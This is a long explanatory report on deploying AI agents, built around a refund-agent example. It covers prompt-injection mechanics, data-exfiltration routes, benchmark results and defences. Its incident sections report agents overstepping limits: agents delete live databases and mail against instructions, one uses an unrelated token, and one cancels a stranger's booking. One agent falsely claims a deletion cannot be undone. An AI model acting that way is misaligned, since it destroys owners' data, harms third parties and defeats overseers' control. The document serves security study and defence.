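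Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API. Nearly half were for software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls. Because the sample consists of individual calls, long programming jobs that make many of them count for more than customer service replies that make only a few.

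### How much freedom do deployed agents have?

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from developers between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They kept the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about autonomy, 68% said their system ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Dana's refund takes four calls, so it would fit within even a five-step limit.

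In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One system for obtaining insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model works freely only within each task. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration, in an isolated test environment. By Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents, most of these systems are closer to workflows, though their builders call them agents. Many of McKinsey's respondents may use the word the same way.

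The sample over-represents successful systems, because Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and events about agents and left out systems that never reached users. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners work and advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

Models have improved since then, and some users now let them run longer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds.

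However, companies have not become steadily more permissive. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% allowed some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%, though a drop that large in one month may partly reflect a different set of respondents.

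### A workflow that Larson moved back to code

Will Larson built agents for internal use at the company Imprint. In *Building an internal agent*, he writes that he began the project convinced that an LLM with tools could handle workflows of any complexity. He still thinks it could, but no longer thinks it is a good solution for every workflow.

One of Larson's workflows was for a chat channel where programmers posted proposed code changes for review. People often forgot to mark changes that had been merged into the main code, so colleagues wasted time opening them. Larson told a model to read the last ten messages, find the link in each, check its status on GitHub and add a "merged" symbol where appropriate. The model usually got this right, but it sometimes marked changes that hadn't been merged. Reviewers then ignored those changes, and nobody could rely on the symbol.

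Larson's team added a setting that lets each workflow run under either a model or a Python script. The script gets the same tools and data as the model, and can call an LLM for a particular step. A script works well for checking whether a change has been merged, because it only has to compare the status GitHub returns with a fixed value. Larson would keep models for the parts of a job that need intelligence.

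The team still starts every workflow with an LLM and finds that this works for many of them. It rewrites a workflow as code only when the model is too unreliable or too slow, which Claude Code can almost always do in one attempt. This reverses Anthropic's advice to start with the simplest arrangement, because the team uses the LLM version as a quick prototype. Larson describes only one company and gives no error rates, but his example shows how an occasional mistake can make an automated result useless.

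### Cost, delay and testing

A script that checks ten links costs almost nothing to run. An agent costs more because the company pays for the model to process the whole conversation again in every round. If each round adds the same amount of text, a refund that takes five rounds requires the model to process 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of text. Suppliers often charge less for repeated text, but the total cost still grows faster than the number of rounds.

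About one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said the same of agents specifically. When 32,000 employees of the network equipment maker Cisco began working with agents, the company did not know how much they would spend. According to Инк, each manager now has a budget of tokens, the units of text suppliers charge for. In the SnapLogic survey, only 42% of respondents said they could accurately forecast their AI and token spending.

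Large jobs can also fill the model's context. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own reasoning all have to fit in the same limited space. If the shop wanted to check 50,000 old refunds against its orders, a script could check them one at a time without showing any of them to a model.

Among the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 66% were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, often because they did work that had previously waited for a person. But 5 of the 20 interview cases needed real-time answers. A webhook receiver also can't keep the sender waiting for minutes, so ordinary code has to accept the message before any agent starts work on it.

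Fixed code is also easier to test. A developer can give the refund pipeline a sample message, check that the right record changes, and run the same test after every update. An agent may take different steps on the next run, and a new model may behave differently from the old one. One team told Pan and colleagues that it kept older models running because newer ones broke its workflows. Three-quarters of the teams they interviewed had no benchmark set of tasks with known answers and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparing versions in live use. An auditor can read a script to find out why it made a refund, and at Larson's company another engineer will have reviewed that script.

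### Agents on top of existing integrations

So far, companies have mostly added agents on top of their existing integrations. MCP servers commonly pass an agent's requests to an existing API, and webhooks start many agent runs. In five of the 20 interview cases, having to work with older systems and their security and compliance rules limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it. The adoption figures above don't count fixed integrations that companies have switched off, so they could miss some cases where agents replaced them.

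Agents more often take over work that people used to do than replace fixed integrations. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 72% of practitioners with deployed systems said they had built them to reduce the hours people spend on tasks. At the refund shop, the agent reads Dana's email, looks up the order and makes the refund, work that a support employee once did by hand. The old webhook pipeline still runs unchanged.

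## Why can an email redirect an agent, and how often do such attacks succeed?

An email can redirect the refund agent because the model bases its tool calls partly on text that a stranger wrote. Dana asked for a refund that the shop was willing to give, but another sender might ask for a list of other customers' orders. The model must decide whether to comply from the text alone. If it complies, the sender has carried out a prompt injection. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the text reaches the model through material it reads, such as an email or a shared document.

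*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", worries that developers who confuse the two will ignore injection because they don't much care whether a chatbot embarrasses its supplier. But a successful injection attack on the refund agent would harm the shop and its customers.

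### Why a model can't be protected like a database

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Suppose the shop's website lets customers look up an order by typing its number, and a careless developer builds the database query by joining the customer's text to the rest of the command. A customer who types a piece of SQL instead of a number can then change what the command does. The standard remedy is a parameterised query:

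```sql
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?
```

The program sends this template to the database and separately sends the customer's text to replace the question mark. The template alone determines what the command does, so the database can only compare whatever the customer types with its stored order numbers.

An LLM has no equivalent of SQL's question mark placeholder. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, but an LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far, and it receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that security engineers who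 treat the two as alike will look for a complete fix that doesn't exist.

Suppliers mark where each message begins and who sent it, and they train models to give the developer's message priority over text that a tool returns. This training helps considerably, as the measurements below show. But the marks are part of the same sequence as the text, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them. Training therefore lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, without the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

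David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same pattern as companies add LLMs to most of their applications, this time without a complete remedy.

### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file and the billing records. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer did not have permission to write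 in that directory, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote statistics on Tymshare's authority and debugging output on the customer's, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

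The refund agent also acts for both the shop and whoever writes in. It uses the shop's authority over the mailbox, the order database and the payment account to handle emailed requests. Dana is entitled to ask about order 4471 but not about her neighbour's order. If `query_orders` checks only the agent's access token, it will return either order.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its use. A Tymshare customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without one for the billing file could not send output there. This works for a compiler because separate parts of its code write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right capability to each. In the refund agent, the same model writes every tool call from the same context, and there is no reliable record of which sentence led to which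 call.

David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. In the refund agent's case, a stranger could then read the support mailbox, search the orders, send email from the shop's address and issue refunds. He suggests that the task may not suit an LLM if the company can't tolerate the risk that remains after limiting what the agent can do.

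### Willison's three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The four refund tools meet these conditions as follows.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | Yes, other customers' messages | Yes, anyone can write to the mailbox | No |
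| `query_orders` | Yes, names, addresses and purchases | Sometimes, if records include text that customers typed | No |
| `send_mail` | No | No | Yes, to any address unless code restricts it |
| `issue_refund` | No | No | No, it returns money to the card that paid |

The agent meets all three conditions, and would still meet them with only `read_mail` and `send_mail`. Removing its access to the order database would reduce what an attacker could steal, but the mailbox itself is full of private correspondence.

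Removing `send_mail` would close the most obvious way for data to leave. Willison warns that there are many others, because any tool that makes a web request can send data out, and so can a link that a person clicks. If the shop's support software shows working links in the agent's closing note, data can leave that way too. He adds that suppliers have usually fixed reported thefts of this kind by closing the route the data took. That leaves the model as easy to mislead as before, so a new tool can reopen the problem.

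An agent that passes Willison's test can still be unsafe, because his three conditions concern only data theft. An attacker who receives no data can still damage records, as happened to Tymshare's billing file, or take money. This requires only untrusted content and a write tool. If the shop removed `send_mail` and left replies to its staff, an email could still lead the agent to refund an order that was delivered eight months ago and has nothing wrong with it. If the agent also had a tool for editing customer records, an email could lead it to change someone's delivery address or delete a note about an earlier fraud. The research on IFTTT recipes separated data theft from this kind of harm with its secrecy and integrity labels.

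### How AgentRedBench measures attacks through business software

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo, an early test of how tool-using agents handle prompt injection. It used four simulated environments and showed that an attacker could make agents with email and calendar tools take actions the attacker had chosen. Models have changed a great deal since then. According to Anthropic, Claude models now score at or near the maximum on most public injection benchmarks, so those benchmarks no longer distinguish one release from the next.

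*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests agents more like the refund agent, using 215 scenarios across simulated versions of 24 business applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each scenario, an honest user asks for an ordinary task, such as updating a customer's account and emailing a summary to the account's owner. The attacker controls only some text inside the applications and can't change the user's request, the agent's code or its tools.

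Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, plays the attacker. It writes new text for each run and gets up to five attempts, with feedback after each failure. Haiku also judges the outcome. GPT-5.4 re-judged 178 attempts and agreed with Haiku on whether there had been harm in 92.1% of them. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm and Haiku did not, so there is no sign that Haiku inflated the results.

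The share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least partly, with no added defence, varied widely between the eight models:

- 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6
- 63.7% to 72.6% for three versions of GPT-5.4
- 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5
- 78.6% to 81.4% for three Gemini models

Of the successful attacks, 64.8% worked on the first attempt. Dingeto and Leeney also ran 50 scenarios in which text in one application influences an action in another, such as an email that leads to a refund. The attacker succeeded against Haiku in 68.0% of them.

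These rates are much higher than an ordinary company should expect per malicious message. The researchers began with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly worked during development, about one in eight. They say that the absolute rates are an upper bound and that the ranking of models is more reliable.

The selection also affects part of the ranking. Dingeto and Leeney chose the scenarios because Haiku failed them, which would produce some gap between Haiku and Sonnet even if the two were equally resistant. They attribute the actual gap of 47.4 points mainly to differences in training. The high Gemini figures are more informative, because they did not choose the scenarios based on Gemini's failures.

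The attacks that worked exploited gaps in the user's request. They changed a message's recipient or content, or put an attacker's link into the agent's reply. In two other groups of scenarios, the user had set an explicit limit, such as allowing changes only to one field, and attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. The attacker's goal also differed between the groups, so the limits may not explain the whole difference. Still, the shop's instruction to "reply to the customer" doesn't specify which address to use, and the shop could easily add that replies may go only to the address on the order. Enforcing this in the code behind `send_mail` would be safer still.

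### What Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 found

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report released with the model in July 2026, gives results from several injection tests. One uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan developed with government institutes in the UK and US and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios in which a successful attack causes irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making an unintended payment. The attacks came from a public competition, and the testers kept 1,130 that worked well across different models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

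| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models through public services that may include safeguards, so the comparison may understate Claude's lead. But Anthropic ran the test itself and helps choose which benchmarks it reports. It excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro because contestants in the original contest had attacked that model directly, while the newer models faced attacks written for other models.

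Anthropic acknowledges that a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so the company also uses attackers that refine their methods. For coding and computer use (operating a screen by clicking and typing), it used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and allowed 200 attempts per scenario. For browser use, professional testers wrote the attacks and had 10 attempts per scenario. The models in the following table used extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

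| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in coding and computer use are "probes" that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls.

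After no attacks succeeded in the browser test, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true rate is zero. By a common rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 3/129, or about 2.3% of scenarios. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* was more cautious about an earlier result, calling a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker a meaningful risk.

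### Why the results can't be lined up

Opus 4.8's measured failure rate depends on the test and on how failures are counted. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with a single attempt and 5.5% with 15 attempts. In the browser test, 31.5% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 63% of scenarios. All four figures are for the model without added safeguards.

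AgentRedBench's 32% attack success rate for Sonnet 4.6 and the Gray Swan benchmark's 2.0% for Opus 5 come from different methods, so the 16-fold gap doesn't measure how much more resistant the newer model is. AgentRedBench chose its scenarios because they had already worked against another Claude model, let the attacker rewrite its text after each failure, and counted partial successes. The Gray Swan benchmark replayed attacks written for other models. AgentRedBench didn't test Opus 5 or GPT-5.6.

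Developers' own reports are no easier to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish different kinds of safety documents and measure prompt injection in different ways. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 uses an internal test of connectors, while Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 uses Gray Swan's tests and its own browser test. A shop choosing between two suppliers would learn more by running the same attacks against its own refund agent with each supplier's model.

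### How far training helps

The clearest evidence that training helps models resist these attacks is the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because Anthropic tested both on the same scenarios. The attacks' success rate per attempt fell by a factor of about 13 in coding and computer use and about 8 in the browser. This level of resistance stops nearly all careless attacks.

However, resistance in one setting doesn't reliably carry over to another. Mythos 5 resisted attacks well in coding, and in computer use only 0.82% of attempts succeeded against it, compared with 2.25% against Sonnet 5. In the browser, the rates were 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. With extended thinking, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

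The developer's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested models on phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into opening a malicious link. Each model had to either open the link or block it. One older model, GPT-4o-mini, missed under 1% of phishing emails when its instructions emphasised security and 97% when they emphasised efficiency. The emails contained no instructions aimed at a model, so these figures measure how well a model judges deception and can't be compared with injection rates. They do suggest that a shop which tells its agent to clear the queue quickly may make it easier to deceive without noticing.

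### How far filters help

A filter checks text before the model reads it. Dingeto and Leeney built AgentRedGuard, a small filter model that scores each tool result and intercepts those that look like attacks. They tested it with three target models on scenarios where attacks had already succeeded. The attack success rate fell from 85.7–87.9% to about 11%, and each check took roughly 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

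In a separate test, AgentRedGuard caught 99.2% of 133 attacks involving applications that were not in its training data. It caught 85.5% of attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini, and between 82% and 89% of attacks of a type missing from its training. It wrongly flagged none of 110 realistic harmless results. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.7%, which would delay up to 270 messages a month for a shop that receives 10,000 harmless emails. Other filters did much worse on the same attacks, though they had not been trained for this kind of text. Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught none, and a filter from Protect AI caught 9.8% and wrongly flagged 13.6% of the harmless results.

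StackOne, the company where Dingeto and Leeney work, made both the benchmark and the filter. More importantly, the test replayed text that attackers had written with no filter in place. An attacker who knows about the filter can revise the text until it passes. The researchers say AgentRedGuard recognises recurring surface features, and an attacker can change those without changing the text's instructions.

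Litvak found a similar weakness in instructions that work like a filter. Some told the model to compare an email's sender with the address of the link inside it, and the best of these caught 93.7% of phishing emails while wrongly blocking 3.8% of legitimate ones. When attackers made the two addresses match, the detection rate fell by as much as half, and most of the models' explanations cited the match as evidence that the email was legitimate. A refund agent that trusts any sender with a genuine order would have the same problem, because an attacker can place a genuine order.

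Another approach marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. David C cites Microsoft research in which this made injection harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly, and he advises buyers to distrust any product said to "stop" prompt injection. Willison is suspicious of filters marketed as catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. In 2025 research cited by Anthropic, Nasr and colleagues found that many published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them.

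An imperfect filter is still useful as a second layer. If it missed 5% of attacks and the model acted on 1% of those that got through, one attack in 2,000 would succeed (0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005), assuming the filter was as good at catching attacks that would fool the model as it was at catching others. Anthropic's results suggest that the share a filter catches varies. In coding, the probes cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking by 70%. They cut those against Mythos 5 by 9%, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11. In computer use, they cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by 28%. The few attacks that can fool a strong model may also be the ones a filter is likely to miss.

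### What happens after a thousand attempts

A low success rate offers limited comfort if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000 emails, which cost almost nothing to send, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

But attempts on the same agent are rarely independent. A text that fails once will often fail again, and so will small variations on it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

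The computer-use results for Opus 5 depart from it even further. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of the 200 attempts worked. If the successes had been spread randomly across the scenarios, each scenario would have had about a 66% chance of at least one success, and around nine would have had at least one.

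Clustering makes the average success rate a poor guide to any one company's risk. Suppose that one agent in ten has a weakness that lets 1% of attempts succeed, while the other nine never fail. The average is still 0.1%. An attacker who sends 1,000 emails to an agent picked at random has about a 10% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% if every agent had the average rate. If the attacker picks the weak agent, however, at least one email will almost certainly succeed, and probably about ten will. The expected number of successes across all the agents is the same in both cases, but with clustering a few companies suffer all of them.

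Attackers can also improve their chances by trying repeatedly, and perhaps by learning from feedback. In AgentRedBench, allowing more attempts raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single text. Letting the attacker adapt to feedback appeared to add another 8.3 points, but with only 96 scenarios the confidence interval ran from −4 to +21, so this gain is uncertain.

Anthropic considers its own tests harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. These obstacles protect a support mailbox less, because anyone can write to it from several addresses, and a refund agent that answers automatically shows the sender how it handled each message. The shop would need to watch for a run of odd requests or failed tool calls, which David C recommends logging because attackers usually have to refine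 an attack before it works.

An attacker could also refine the text against a copy of the agent, where nobody is watching, and then send a single email to each shop that uses a similar agent. Many shops could run refund agents on the same model with similar instructions and tools, and some of the Gray Swan attacks worked even across different models.

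## What has gone wrong with agents connected to email, databases and APIs?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that text from an outsider can make a company's agent act against the company. But in the best-documented thefts of company data, the thieves used stolen access tokens and did not have to deceive a model. Agents have also destroyed data when nobody was attacking them. Demonstrations should be considered separately from actual attacks and accidents because they show only that an attack was possible, not that anyone was harmed.

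### Email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats they can read. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs published EchoLeak, a demonstration that an outsider could steal confidential data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, and Dingeto and Leeney cite it as a "zero-click" compromise. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the outsider's email together with confidential documents, and put data from the documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the outsider's server.

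Copilot did this without a tool like the refund agent's `send_mail`. The browser made the outgoing request, so a reviewer who checked only Copilot's list of tools would have missed how data could get out. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers.

Similar leaks have appeared since. The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a catalogue from the French security company Intrinsec, describes "Copirate 365", which researchers presented at the DEF CON conference in 2026. The attack made Copilot search for emails, passwords and files and send them out through another kind of content that the browser loads. It could also store the attacker's instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they would affect later conversations.

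In September 2026, Check Point Research demonstrated a leak between ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI runs each account's code in a container that can't contact other accounts' containers. But *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, from TechRadar, explains that all the containers could reach one internal service that supplied software packages. Containers could attach notes to the service's items and read each other's notes. In the demonstration, ChatGPT fetched a victim's email through a connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker's session could collect it. The victim first had to use a prompt or open a shared conversation from the attacker. OpenAI has since stopped using the service.

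At least one programmer stole email through a counterfeit package called `postmark-mcp`. Postmark delivers email for other companies' software, and the package was an MCP server that let an agent send mail through it. Early versions worked as advertised, but the security firm Koi Security reported in September 2025 that a later one secretly sent a copy of every outgoing message to the package's author. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* lists the case among the dangers of MCP's rapid adoption.

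If the refund shop had used this package behind `send_mail`, Dana would have received her reply as usual and the package's author would have received a copy. The model would have done nothing wrong, and a rule in the shop's code that allowed replies only to the address on the order would not have helped, because the package added the second recipient after that check. The author removed the package from npm, the public library that distributed it, but copies that companies had already installed kept working. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and told users to uninstall it and replace their credentials. Koi Security estimated that hundreds of organisations had used it, but nobody has published a count of the stolen messages.

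Two accidents with email happened early in 2026. In January, Microsoft found that Copilot's chat was summarising messages with confidentiality labels in users' drafts and sent mail. Companies attach these labels partly to keep automated tools away from a message, but they had not stopped Copilot. Microsoft fixed the fault and said that Copilot had shown nobody anything they couldn't already open, so the harm was smaller than in a leak to an outsider.

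A month later, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave her Gmail account to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It had worked well on a test account. On her main mailbox it deleted and archived hundreds of messages while she told it to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. Yue said the larger mailbox had overfilled the model's context, so the software shortened the conversation and dropped her instruction to wait for approval. The test account had been too small for this to happen.

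### Databases and files

Supabase hosts databases for other companies and offers an MCP server through which agents can query them. In mid-2025, the security firm General Analysis built a small support system on Supabase to test what a customer's message could do. The system stored customers' tickets in one table and secret tokens that no customer should see in another. A developer then used Cursor, a programming tool with an agent, to look at the latest tickets.

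The agent's credential let it read and change everything, including rows that the database's access rules hid from ordinary users. One ticket led the agent to read the secret table and write its contents into the ticket's reply thread, where the customer could see them. The attacker needed only the ability to file a ticket. A filter on outgoing email or web traffic would not have caught the leak, because the data left through the same table that the ticket had come in through.

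General Analysis had created the system and its secrets for the test, so no real customer lost data. The refund agent could be exposed in a similar way, because an unrestricted database credential behind `query_orders` would give access to every table. General Analysis recommended a read-only setting, which would have stopped the agent from posting the secrets in the thread. Supabase now recommends that setting too, and advises developers not to connect its MCP server to live data.

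An agent can do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a service on which people build applications by describing them to a model, for a trial project. He had told Replit's agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It then wrote that the deletion couldn't be reversed, but Lemkin tried the restore function himself and got the data back.

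The agent could run any command on the live database, and the only safeguard was an instruction in its context. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Both changes remove permissions from the agent, which is more reliable than giving it a firmer instruction.

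In April 2026, a company lost its database even though the agent that deleted it was working in a separate staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent, Cursor running on Claude, found that a credential didn't match, searched for another, and found an API token in an unrelated file. Intrinsec reports that this token carried blanket permissions on Railway, the service that hosted the company's live systems. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database, apparently to fix the mismatch. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups.

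Nobody had given the agent that token for the task, so a reviewer who listed only the permissions the company meant to grant would have concluded that the agent couldn't reach the live database. Intrinsec recommends narrower permissions and human approval for destructive actions. Storing backups where the same token couldn't delete them would have helped at least as much.

These accidents have continued with newer models. In July 2026, SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Opus 5 did well in prompt injection tests, but those don't measure whether it can distinguish a live database from a test one.

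TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a similar confusion over files in September. A developer told Claude Code to make copies, work on them, and leave the originals alone. Ten of its 11 repair jobs went smoothly, but the last involved replacing an old test folder that contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that point to another location. The cleanup followed them into the originals and deleted around 55,550 files in under two minutes, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It also deleted the stored history that the developer could have used to restore the rest. The account rests on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

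### APIs and stored tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites. Customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Drift therefore held an access token for each customer's Salesforce account.

Between 8 and 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export records from Salesforce accounts, then searched the records for passwords and keys. Google's Threat Intelligence Group said that more than 700 organisations could be affected. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were genuine, so the thieves did not have to write anything for Drift's model to read. Salesloft's investigators later found that an intruder had entered the company's GitHub account months earlier, moved on to Drift's cloud systems, and taken the tokens from there.

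Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, but customers still had more to fix, because stolen support cases can contain credentials. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text of its support cases, where customers and staff had pasted them. It replaced them all, though it had seen no sign that anyone had misused them.

The Context.ai case began in the same way and went further. Context.ai sold an office suite whose agents could act in the user's other applications. Its customers included at least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. The theft proceeded in four steps:

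1. In about February 2026, malware that steals credentials infected Context.ai, according to the security company Trend Micro.
2. An intruder entered Context.ai's cloud systems and probably took users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that the Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.
3. The attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through it the employee's Vercel account.
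4. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys.

The attacker read variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a value back (Vercel, 2026). Vercel first identified a limited subset of customers whose values the attacker had read and later found a small number of additional accounts, but it has not published a total.

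Vercel traced the incident to the break-in at Context.ai. Context.ai pointed out that Vercel was not a customer and that Vercel's Google settings appeared to have let one employee grant such broad access to a company account. Both explanations can be true, since either a better-protected token store at Context.ai or a stricter setting at Vercel would have prevented the incident.

Context.ai closed the product. Vercel told customers to replace every exposed credential and warned them that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen database password would still work. According to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), Vercel also made "sensitive" the default for new variables. Vercel declared all its repairs complete on 16 October, about six months after it disclosed the theft.

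Tenet Security's "Agentjacking" demonstration worked by deceiving a model with false error reports. Programs that use the monitoring service Sentry send it their errors through an address that is often public, so an outsider can submit a false one. When a developer asks a coding agent to investigate recent errors, the agent fetches the false error through Sentry's MCP server. In Tenet's tests, such errors led agents to run software chosen by the attacker, using the developer's permissions. According to Intrinsec's summary, 2,388 organisations were open to false reports, and more than 100 agents acted on the ones Tenet submitted.

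Sentry's address resembles the webhook receiver in the refund pipeline, but anyone can use it without a secret. That was tolerable while people read the reports, but it became dangerous when developers gave the reports to an agent that could run commands.

### The gym-booking agent

Andrew, an Australian who works for a company that sells AI products, asked OpenClaw to book his gym classes. The agent found that it could book months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether there was a way to move up. The agent discovered that the booking system's API let any user cancel anyone's reservation. It tried this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through.

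Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back, but it couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent's message that Andrew had moved from fourth place to third. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says he took first place, which is less likely, because removing one person from the top moves everyone else up by only one place.

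The agent had only the access of an ordinary gym member. The website hid the forbidden actions, but the API behind it didn't check who was making each request. A human member could have found the same flaw, though few would look for one to save a place in a queue. The agent looked because Andrew had asked whether there was a way, and it tested the answer on a live booking.

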